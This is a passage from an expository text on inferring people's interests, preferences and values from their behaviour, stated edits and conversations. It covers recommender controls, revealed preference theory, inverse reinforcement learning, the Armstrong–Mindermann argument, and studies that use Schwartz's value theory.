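Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A good recommender should do this for someone whose tastes have changed back, but for someone trying to stop gambling, a few weak moments can undo a deliberate decision. The system would need to know whether "Not interested" meant "I'm bored with this" or "don't let me have this", but users press the same button for both.

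The accounts were more persistent than most people, and they didn't replace the old topic with a new one. The button is also hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

TikTok has also offered topic sliders. Tubefilter's *Want a new For You Page?* (2024) lists "creative arts", "current affairs" and "humor" among the categories. These categories were too broad to help Ace Bannon, who wanted to learn about autism without seeing diaries of childhood trauma. Kaplan and colleagues did not test the sliders or TikTok's option to refresh the whole feed.

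Their data suggest how long a reset might last. After a new account was used to search for a topic and watch 25 videos on it, that topic made up 38% to 45% of the next 200 videos. The TikTok users in Masood and colleagues' study saw 332 videos a day, so someone who resets their feed and returns to their old habits could have much the same feed again within a day. A reset is most useful to a person whose habits have already changed, or whose flatmate has moved out.

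### Editing the profile in words

Buttons act on one video or channel at a time, and the user never sees what the system inferred from a press. Meta's CLEAR lets people correct the inference, for example by deleting "Reality TV" from their list of interests and adding "Painting". Guo and colleagues store these edits separately from the inferred interests and give them priority, so later inferences cannot override them.

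Users can delete inaccurate interests. They judged about 11.5% of the displayed interests inaccurate, and most of these came from passing phases or from content they had viewed without personal interest. Users can also add interests the system missed, including true ones it hid because they had fewer than three supporting events. Interests added by hand need no supporting events.

To make a declared interest affect what a user sees, CLEAR searches for matching videos, raises their ranking scores and reserves a few places for them near the top of the feed. Guo and colleagues measured what each step contributes by switching the steps off one after another for randomly chosen users and counting how many newly declared interests received a matching video on the same day.

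| Step removed | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher ranking scores | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places | 11.1 points |
| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All three | 33.5 points |

With everything switched on, the average user got a matching video the same day for 79.6% of new interests. Many would have received one anyway, because an ordinary feed sometimes includes the topic by chance.

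Removing an interest is harder, because similar videos can still reach the feed by other routes. Adding a step that ranked such videos lower reduced the return of suppressed interests by 11.8% on the same day and 24% after four weeks, compared with the existing filter alone. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often suppressed interests still return.

Meta is reporting on its own product here, and its employees chose the measures. An outside audit like the one Kaplan and colleagues ran on TikTok would be a good check. The list also shows only some of what the recommender has learned. Someone can delete "Reality TV" from it while the numbers behind the phrases still reflect years of watching those shows.

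### Liked more but watched less

In CLEAR, people gave more positive feedback on the videos they had asked for than on other videos, but spent less time on them. Among users with at least one declared interest, recommendations that matched a declared interest got likes 11.55% of the time, compared with 9.90% for other recommendations. Positive feedback through the content controls outnumbered negative feedback by 6.4 to 1 for matching videos and about 3 to 1 for the others. But people spent 10% less time on the matching videos and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip them within three seconds.

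In a system that ranks by watch time, this would count as evidence that people are wrong about their own interests, but in one that ranks by likes, it would count as evidence that the edits improved the feed.

The comparison was not randomised, so it cannot decide between several possible explanations. People may declare interests they wish they had, then skip the videos that match them. The matching videos may be shorter, or worse examples of their topic, since CLEAR ranks them higher before it can predict which ones suit the person. Or the other videos may hold attention without being wanted, like the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Likes are not neutral evidence either, because people who edit their interests may also use likes to steer their recommendations.

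A sensible rule is to use each signal for the decision it suits. The system should use the declaration to decide whether a topic belongs in the feed, because the person made it deliberately for that purpose. Watch time, adjusted for length, can then help the system choose among videos on the topic. If someone who asked for painting skips most of the painting videos, the system should first try better ones. If they skip those too, for weeks, the declaration and the behaviour conflict, and the system should ask the person, because more watch data will not settle which is right.

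### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking users is worthwhile if the answer is likely to change what the system does and the change matters more than the interruption. Suppose a wrongly inferred interest leads to 50 unwanted videos, and losing a true interest is equally bad. If 11.5% of inferred interests are wrong, as in CLEAR's displayed list, asking about one inferred interest prevents 0.115 × 50 = 5.75 unwanted videos on average, provided users answer correctly.

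But people make mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking still removes most false interests, which saves 5.2 videos. It also removes some true ones, and because true interests are far more common, this loses 4.4. The net saving is only about 0.75 videos, which is probably not enough to justify the annoyance of being asked. For an interest that is as likely to be wrong as right, the same question saves 20.

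A system should ask about inferences that could easily be right or wrong and would persist if left uncorrected. It doesn't need to ask about a mistakenly inferred preference that will fade after nine showings. When the stakes are high, it should ask about less likely inferences too. For example, an assistant planning a meal should ask about a possible nut allergy even if the person probably doesn't have one.

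People soon stop answering frequent questions. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a project that recommends news in a newsletter. Surveys seemed especially useful there because many readers are content to read the headlines without clicking. The project kept its weekly surveys short, but very few people engaged with them.

One alternative is to learn from which options people try when they are free to browse. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) had 25 people design signals for a small household robot, such as the sound it makes when it finds a lost item. Participants could browse up to 100 options at a time and try any that looked interesting. The researchers treated the options a person tried as more like one another than like the ones they ignored, and used this to learn which features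 of a signal people care about. With 42 new participants, identifying a person's preferences took fewer questions using these features than using features learned from the signals alone.

### What a correction tells the system

When someone does step in, the system still has to interpret the correction. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. Their method infers from each correction that the person preferred the new movement to the one the robot was about to make, without assuming that the new movement is the person's ideal.

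The timing of a correction is also evidence. If the person let the robot carry on for a while and then stopped it, its behaviour was probably acceptable at first and got worse. Comparisons between the new movement and the planned one were best for inferring what the person wanted the robot to do. Comparisons among the moments before the interruption predicted well when people would step in. Using both kinds of comparison worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections the system had not seen before.

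Recommenders could use the same reasoning, though Wang and Fitzgerald tested it only on robots. Someone who presses "Not interested" on the fifth trauma diary in a row may have been happy with the first two and want fewer, not none. TiVo made the opposite mistake with Basil Iwanyk's war films, taking a correction as a sign that he loved them.

### How stated preferences go wrong

Answers and edits can overgeneralise in the same four directions as inferences from behaviour. Someone who tells an assistant "I love spicy food" rarely mentions exceptions, such as meals they share. Someone who deletes "Reality TV" may only have been tired of one programme. People also describe who they would like to be, and their answers can change within days, as some did when people compared the same ChatGPT responses a second time.

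Errors that develop as interests change may be the hardest to notice. In CLEAR, an inferred interest can expire when the supporting evidence fades, but a declared one stays until the user changes it. A couple who add "wedding venues" to their interests will still have it listed after the wedding unless one of them deletes it. The system could ask them once whether to remove it, if they have skipped every venue it showed for a month.

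## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about values

Most remedies for a wrong inference apply to interests and preferences. To infer a value, a system also has to work out why a person makes the choices they do. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a record of choices can show that.

### Choices as preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed an approach to consumer behaviour that grew into revealed preference theory. If a shopper buys tea when they could have had coffee for the same price, the purchase reveals a preference for tea. Classical theories of utility start from a preference, such as a desire for pleasure, and derive the choice from it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from the choice instead, and treats a preference ordering as just a formal representation of what people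 choose. An economist who works this way needs no view of people's motives, as long as their choices are consistent with one another.

People may choose out of duty or good manners, so a choice need not show what the chooser would like best, as Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives the example of a dinner guest who would enjoy an apple but politely leaves the last one in the fruit basket. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. As revealed preferences, these choices contradict each other, because the guest prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. Yet they make sense for someone who likes apples but doesn't take the last one. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as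 the person's objectives, values or norms.

An assistant might see a user order very spicy noodles when alone and mild ones when sharing. The user's taste for spice may come and go, or it may be constant and the user may order mild food for their guests' comfort. Only the second explanation involves a value, and the assistant cannot tell from the orders alone which is right.

Another common criticism of revealed preference theory is that it depends on mental states. Suppose Ben picks up a can of anchovies because he thinks it contains tuna. We can infer from his choice that he likes tuna only if we know what he believed. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that this criticism establishes very little. Economists have to refer to mental states when they describe a person's options, so Ben's option was "a can he thought contained tuna", but they can still treat preferences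 as patterns in behaviour.

A similar move would answer Sen. If "the last apple" and "an apple when there are others" are different options, the guest's choices no longer conflict. This works well for an economist forecasting apple sales, but for someone building a user profile, the log has to record whether the apple was the last one, and somebody has to decide which such details matter. If every basket counted as a new option, no two choices could conflict, and none would help to predict the next. Even with the right descriptions, the log shows only a preference, not the motive behind it. The guest may have left the last apple to be kind or to avoid looking greedy, and those motives would lead to different choices when nobody was watching.

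Critics also object that preferences cannot explain choices if they are only patterns in those choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a pattern can explain many separate facts by unifying them. In that sense, "prefers tea" explains a hundred purchases of tea, though it gives no reason for them.

*Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) argues that modern versions of the theory partly escape Sen's criticism, but that the criticism still applies outside consumer choice and markets. One difficulty is that preferences can be incomplete, meaning that a person doesn't rank some options against each other. Someone torn between two careers still has to take one of the jobs, and in a log of choices, that will look like a preference they may not have had.

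### Working backwards from actions to rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to take the actions that earn it the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from a record of someone's actions to a reward function that would account for them. For this it needs a behavioural model, a rule for how a person with a given reward function would act. The simplest rule is that people always do what is best by their own lights, but everyone makes mistakes. A common alternative, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for them:

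probability of an action ∝ exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If an action has later consequences, the reward includes those too. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the more rewarding action. At zero they choose at random, and at a high value they almost always choose the best option. A negative β would mean that they tend to choose the worse one. With only two options, the formula becomes:

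chance of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in reward))

Suppose someone scrolls past their bedtime on 73% of nights. For the formula to give 0.73, β times the difference in reward between scrolling and sleeping has to be 1. The record fixes nothing else, so all of these people would behave in the same way:

| Reward of scrolling minus reward of sleep | β | Description of the person | Nights spent scrolling |
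|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Mildly prefers scrolling and chooses fairly reliably | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1 | Strongly prefers scrolling but chooses erratically | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers sleep but tends to choose the worse option | 73% |

The data can identify the product of β and the difference, but not either number separately. Ten more years of data would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but would not rule out any row of the table.

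The unit of reward is arbitrary, so a difference of 10 ranks two options the same way as a difference of 1. The size matters only when it is weighed against something else, such as the nuisance of a bedtime lock on the phone. The sign matters much more, because it determines whether the phone would help its user by offering another video or by switching itself off.

Someone who tends to choose the worse option in everything is hard to imagine, but an ordinary weakness can also reverse the sign of the inferred preference. Suppose a person chooses fairly reliably, with a β of 1, and prefers sleep to scrolling by 1. But late at night, the pull of the next video adds 2 to the value inside exp for scrolling, whatever the person wants. The total is −1 + 2 = 1, which again gives a 73% chance of scrolling. The owner of the smart pantry had the same trouble with Doritos, which is why Kleinberg and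 colleagues called inferring wants from behaviour an inversion problem.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this a general argument. They call whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including every bias and lapse, the "planner". In the bedtime example, the planner is the formula with its β and any late-night pull. They also assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any platform knows. Their argument has six steps.

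1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function and a planner together, and the observer sees only the behaviour.
2. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The proof is short: take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.
3. The observer therefore needs some other way to choose between the pairs that fit. An obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The simplest pair is the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
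4. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do at each moment, and so never makes a mistake. Either takes only a few lines of code on top of a description of the behaviour. No pair can be much shorter than that description, because any pair that fits can be used to generate the behaviour.
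5. A sensible pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Behaviour doesn't settle this, and people's judgements of it vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.
6. Every sensible pair has a mirror image of about the same length, with both the reward function and the planner reversed. It describes someone who wants the opposite and is just as bad at getting it as the original person is good.

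Favouring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour therefore cannot distinguish their values from the exact opposite. The observer has to add assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, because no amount of observation can supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

The researchers prove most of the steps, provided that the programming language can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in little code. They conjecture that a sensible pair is longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are. Even if the conjecture were false, the mirror image would still be a problem.

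### Assumptions that make the inference possible

People work out what others want all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Nobody would think to state something so obvious, and they think a full list of such assumptions would be far too complex to write out.

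A few assumptions may be enough to answer a particular question if there is more than one kind of evidence. Suppose the scroller can decide at noon whether to lock the phone at bedtime, and chooses the lock on 73% of days. If β is 1 at both times, what the person wants doesn't change between noon and midnight, and the late-night pull doesn't affect noon choices, then the noon choices show that the person prefers sleep by 1, and the night-time choices show that the pull is 2. Without these assumptions, the same record could describe someone who locks the phone out of guilt and enjoys every late night.

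What people say can also be used to infer their values. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their recommendations and usage over the past month, then asking, after they have had time to reflect, how well it matches their goals. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, these answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires the assumption that calm reflection is a better guide to what people want than what they scroll through when tired. Most people would probably accept that assumption, though they might make an exception for someone who is always too hard on themselves.

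The way a person reaches a decision can also be evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If we could see the steps behind her decision, we might be able to tell which motive she had by checking whether she judged her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to work out what each step in her brain stood for. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice people would watch what she does in other circumstances, such as when she already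 knows Bob's cards, and would rely on many normative assumptions to interpret it.

Another approach is to learn people's biases from data together with their preferences. Earlier researchers had done this for particular biases, such as valuing the near future so highly that plans change as the moment approaches. That bias is recognisable because the person plans at noon to sleep that night, then chooses scrolling at midnight. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a promising attempt to learn the planner more generally, which starts from a noisily rational planner, like the Boltzmann formula, and adapts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. The starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which people mostly pursue what they want.

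### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Every model of human error will be at least a little wrong, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model lead only to small mistakes in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes do not change the inferred ranking of all possible courses of action. The Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β, as long as the true value is positive, and the model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error.

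The Boltzmann model does better if the system only has to identify the best action. It then works despite any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other. Someone who prefers sleep but scrolls on 73% of nights does not meet this condition.

Models that include future rewards also need a discount factor, which measures how much a reward tomorrow is worth today. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct result, as Skalse and Abate had assumed in 2022 that it would.

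The bedtime example shows why. Suppose the system assumes that a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 of the same reward tonight. If any reward function is altered so that staying up brings 900 more tonight and 1,000 less tomorrow, the changes cancel out, since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Both functions then predict the same behaviour, so the system cannot determine which is right. But if the person's true factor is 0.89, the alteration makes staying up worth 900 − 890 = 10 more to them, which is enough to turn a mild preference for sleep into a strong preference for scrolling.

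A system's wrong belief about what an action leads to can be just as damaging. Suppose an app opens on either a message from a friend or an advertisement, and the system believes that each appears half the time. It infers that opening the app is worth 1 to the person on average. That average fits a person who values a message at 10 and an advertisement at −8, but it also fits one with the opposite values. If messages really appear 60% of the time, and the person knows this, opening the app is worth 2.8 to the first person and −0.8 to the second.

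Small errors in the record of behaviour can also reverse the result. With a β of 1, someone who scrolls on 50.1% of nights slightly prefers scrolling, and someone who scrolls on 49.9% slightly prefers sleep. It would take about 250,000 nights for the gap between them to reach two standard errors. Little is at stake when people are this close to indifferent, but Skalse and Abate prove that the same reversal can happen with large rewards if most of them cancel out, as the 900 and the 1,000 did.

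These are worst-case results, so a single unusual reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few people have a reward function that gives them 900 units for an evening's scrolling and takes away 1,000 the next day. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the system to plausible reward functions might avoid some of these failures, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

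*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) suggests, based on simulations, that more ordinary errors also matter. A simulated person moved around a grid while still learning how it worked. Two squares gave rewards, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions. A system that assumed the person had already settled into a fixed way of acting gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing, even after 181 attempts. The person's earliest attempts misled it most. A system that accounted for the person's learning did much better, even when its model of how they learned was somewhat wrong.

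People who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than people who have finished learning. In another of the researchers' examples, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. Someone who knows that the buttons have no effect on which fruit appears has no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again shows that they liked the apple. Giles and Chan note that users of recommenders may also be learning, since people might not know how much they enjoy a kind of music until they have tried it. A new user's first responses could therefore be especially informative or especially misleading, depending on whether the system takes this learning into account.

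### What recommender data add

Recommender studies measure how far real people's actions diverge, which the theory does not. In Epstein and colleagues' study of X, reposts tended to match people's stated values but replies did not. A model that treats every action as an equally noisy pursuit of the same values would therefore be wrong about these users. Cen and colleagues found that people also change their behaviour according to what they think the algorithm will do with it, so an accurate model has to include the person's beliefs about the system, just as it had to include Ben's beliefs about the can.

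These studies cannot show which actions reflect what people value. Epstein and colleagues and Milli and colleagues both compared engagement with what people said. A gap between the two shows that engagement is a worse guide to people's values only if their statements are assumed to be a better one, and that assumption is normative. Someone who thinks that people flatter themselves in surveys could conclude from the same figures that the surveys were wrong.

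A simulation avoids this problem because its designers decide what the user values. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that picks one video a day from 1,000 for each user. Five features of a video, such as its genre and story, concern the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliffhangers, exploit the user's weaknesses. The chance of a full watch is:

exp(−preference mismatch − weakness mismatch)

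Each mismatch is the squared distance between the video's five features and the user's five. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100 × preference mismatch to the user, and doing something else is worth zero. If a video has a preference mismatch of 0.05 and a weakness mismatch of 0.6, the user watches it with probability 52% and gains 5. If the preference mismatch is 0.2 and the weakness mismatch is 0.05, the user watches with probability 78% and loses 10.

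A system with complete information about the users that chose videos to get full watches got them about 77% of the time, but the users' average reward was about −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got full watches about 46% of the time, and the average reward was about 3.

The two mismatches play the same part in the formula for watching. Swapping the labels "preference" and "weakness" would change the rewards completely but leave every prediction about what users watch the same, so no watch history could reveal the swap. The simulation doesn't show how much of real viewing is due to weakness, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formula and made both influences equally strong.

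### Inferring values from other values

Even a system that had a perfect model of human error and read every action correctly would lack evidence about most of what people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. His broad definition of a value covers any outcome a person would care about if they encountered it.

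Recommenders fill gaps in their evidence about one person with data from other people, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that this works for Spotify. He doubts that it would work everywhere, because many situations are too personal for other people's data to be a reliable guide, and unprecedented events have no data at all. The problem also grows with the power of the system, since a system that can affect much of a person's life needs to know their opinions on much more than music.

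His solution relies on the fact that people want many things for the sake of other things. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu and believes that the vaccine helps. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and would have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx would have the system represent the link between the two:

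value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

Intrinsic value is how much the person cares about the outcome for its own sake. In the vaccination example, the impact is the expected value of Miriam's health if she is vaccinated, minus its expected value if she is not:

impact = [V(flu) × P(flu if vaccinated) + V(no flu) × P(no flu if vaccinated)] − [V(flu) × P(flu if not vaccinated) + V(no flu) × P(no flu if not vaccinated)]

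V stands for how much Miriam values an outcome, and P for how likely she believes it to be. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be zero.

The same links let the system predict values that Miriam has never expressed. If she wants to avoid flu, she would probably want a colleague who has it to stay at home. According to de Font-Reaulx, this is why we can be confident that strangers don't want scorpions in their bedrooms, and can expect people to oppose catastrophes that have never occurred.

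However, the method depends heavily on getting the first link right. Suppose Miriam got the vaccine mainly because her employer requires it, and she would value having flu at only −10, not the −100 the system inferred. A friend then invites her to a crowded concert, which she would enjoy by 3 and which would raise her risk of flu by 5 percentage points. The system calculates 3 − 5 = −2 and advises her to stay at home. The correct value is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so she should go. This one misreading would lead to similar mistakes about trains, parties and visits to friends with young children.

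These mistakes would also be hard to notice from the profile alone, because the predictions would all agree with one another. If the system is 80% sure of its first inference and bases twenty predictions on it, they are probably all well founded, but there is a one in five chance that none of them is. The system shouldn't expect a mix of 16 well-founded predictions and four unfounded ones. Treating their agreement as confirmation would be the same error as counting three autoplayed videos as three separate signs of interest.

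De Font-Reaulx's method also needs the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It assumes that people pursue their aims fairly sensibly given their beliefs, and he cites a large body of neuroscience to support this. But the evidence that brains estimate expected value doesn't show which of several possible aims led Miriam to the clinic. The formula also needs her beliefs, which may be false. He gives the example of a person who smokes only because they believe it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke.

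The scorpion and the catastrophe are easy cases because almost everyone agrees about them. The prediction about a stranger's bedroom comes from knowledge of people in general, not from that stranger's history. It is much harder to predict how a particular person would trade one value against another, such as a parent's safety against their independence. The formula can combine these values given the weight the person puts on each, but it cannot supply the weights. Nor can it predict what someone cares about for its own sake, since by definition no other value explains that.

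One practical advantage of the links over a list of separate interests is that a correction spreads as easily as an error. If someone asked Miriam why she got the vaccine and she said her job required it, the system could revise its advice about the concert, the trains and the parties all at once.

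## Checking an inferred value profile against the person

Miriam could correct the inference about her vaccination because someone asked her the right question. To check a whole profile of values, a builder needs a list of values that both the system and the person can use, and some evidence about the person that the system did not use to infer the profile.

### Ten values and a questionnaire

Most researchers who have tried this use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people share ten basic values but rank them differently. The definitions here are mostly from *Values, Attitudes Toward Interpersonal Violence, and Interpersonal Violent Behavior*.

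| Value | What matters to someone who holds it |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment |
| Achievement | Personal success and showing competence |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety, harmony and social stability |
| Conformity | Keeping to social norms and other people's expectations |
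| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture and religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance, justice and care for nature |

The list forms a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and conformity, tend to conflict. A later version divides the ten into 19 narrower values.

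Researchers measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. People read short descriptions of someone, for example someone who thinks it important to care for nature, and rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The current version has 57 descriptions, three for each of the 19 values. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores to see which values that person puts above others. A 4 for tradition becomes −1 for someone whose average is 5, and +1 for someone whose average is 3.

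### How closely values and behaviour are related

Even when people report both their values and their behaviour, the two are often only loosely related. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found strong relations for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suggest that social norms partly obscure the connection. For example, most people will help a colleague who drops a pile of papers, whether or not they rank benevolence highly, so helping is weak evidence that they do.

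For *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each of 209 everyday acts in the past year, then gave them a values questionnaire about two weeks later. Most single acts correlated only weakly with any value. Attending a religious service correlated at 0.33 with tradition, which was among the highest correlations, while washing dishes correlated at 0.14 with concern for equality and justice. When the researchers combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlations rose to between 0.25 and 0.45, averaging 0.32. They had picked those acts using the same data, so the correlations would probably be lower for new people.

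A correlation is the same in both directions, so these figures also indicate how well a system could infer values from such acts. Suppose a system guesses that people who do the ten acts more than average also hold the value more than average, and that the others hold it less. If both measures follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, then:

chance of a correct guess = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

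With a correlation of 0.32, the guess is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Being right 80% of the time would take a correlation of 0.81.

This is not a hard limit, because a platform can record many more than ten acts. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) also found that the relation between a value and behaviour is stronger when the value is more important to the person. A system may therefore be better at recognising what a person cares about most than at ranking the values they care little about.

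Some acts would remain ambiguous no matter how many of them a system recorded. One parent may join a school's governing board to help the children, and another to gain influence. These motives are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* also points out that the same value can lead to different behaviour in different social groups.

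### Readers disagree about the values in a text

Readers disagree about which values a text expresses, so text may not be better evidence than clicks, even though people often write about what matters to them. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trained 1,079 Americans in the definitions of the 19 values, then had each of them rate 30 posts from X for those values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility.

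The table shows how closely one person's ratings of a post matched those from other sources.

| Source of the other ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual rater | 0.334 |

The correlations make agreement look worse than it was. If two people each see a different single value in a post, their correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave the pair out. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the size of the correlations.

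For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in posts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. The study measured which values readers saw in a post, not whether the writer held them, so a model that agreed perfectly with readers could still be wrong about the writer.

### Values inferred from a month of conversation

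*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared inferred values with people's own answers to 57 questions. Twenty people in their twenties each had about eight conversations with a chatbot called Day, over 24 days on average. Day's instructions were to chat like a curious friend, with no mention of values. A language model then read each person's conversations and predicted their answers to the questions.

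The model's scores matched people's own scores exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Being within one point is a loose test, because a system that always answered 4 would pass it for anyone who answered 3, 4 or 5. The rank correlation between the inferred and self-reported values was about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate.

The participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers, and five preferred the model's. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale. So when an inferred profile differs from a person's questionnaire answers, the error may be in the answers.

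Some of the model's mistakes came from treating a topic's absence from the conversations as evidence that it didn't matter to the person. One participant had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of living in a secure and stable country. The subject never came up in his conversations, and the model gave it a 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues think the fluent explanation led him to doubt his own view, though he may have learned something about himself.

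By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. As the researchers stress, this finding is about participants' impressions, so it doesn't show that their profiles were accurate.

### A separate profile for each relationship

Chatbot histories record only how people behave with a chatbot. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) instead used messages that people had already exchanged with friends, family and colleagues. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs, and the system built a separate profile of Schwartz's ten values for each log. The paper calls these "demonstrated values", meaning the values a person expresses in a particular relationship, and does not treat them as estimates of what the person values in general.

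The system divides each log into conversations wherever there is a gap of more than two hours. A language model rates each value in each conversation from 1 (the person rejects it) to 5 (the person strongly demonstrates it). The profile is a weighted average of these ratings, with

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insightfulness) × confidence

where the model scores how revealing the conversation is and how clear the evidence for that value is, both on a scale that runs here from 0 to 1. A greeting therefore counts for much less than a long talk about whether to change jobs.

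If a conversation contains no evidence about a value, the model records "no data" and the system leaves that rating out of the average. In early trials without this option, the model gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. This would have distorted some values far more than others. Self-direction received a rating in over 94% of conversations, but tradition in only 18%. Suppose a person's real ratings for both average 4, and the model gives a 1 whenever a value does not come up. With equal weights, the averages become:

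self-direction = 0.94 × 4 + 0.06 × 1 ≈ 3.8

tradition = 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 1 ≈ 1.5

Someone who demonstrates both values equally would then appear to reject tradition, simply because it seldom comes up in text messages.

In one of two tests of the profiles, Koo and colleagues built each profile from 70% of the conversations in a log, then used the profiles to guess which relationship each held-out conversation came from. The guesses were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The profiles evidently captured something that differed between relationships, but it may partly have been the subject of conversation. One participant's profile showed achievement as a strong value in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, and he attributed this to what the group talked about.

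In the other test, before seeing any results, participants answered up to ten questions about whether they showed more of a particular value towards one person or group than another. The odds of a response further towards agreement rose by a factor of 1.78 for each standard deviation of difference between the system's ratings for the two. Excluding neutral answers, participants and the system agreed on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time. The researchers asked only about the largest statistically significant differences in the system's ratings, so the result is weak evidence about subtle ones.

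A profile built from one relationship may not describe the person in another. One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led than in the other. An assistant that saw only the messages from the project he led might conclude that he likes to be in charge and advise him accordingly about a disagreement with his sister. Averaging the two profiles might not help, because the result might not describe him in either group.

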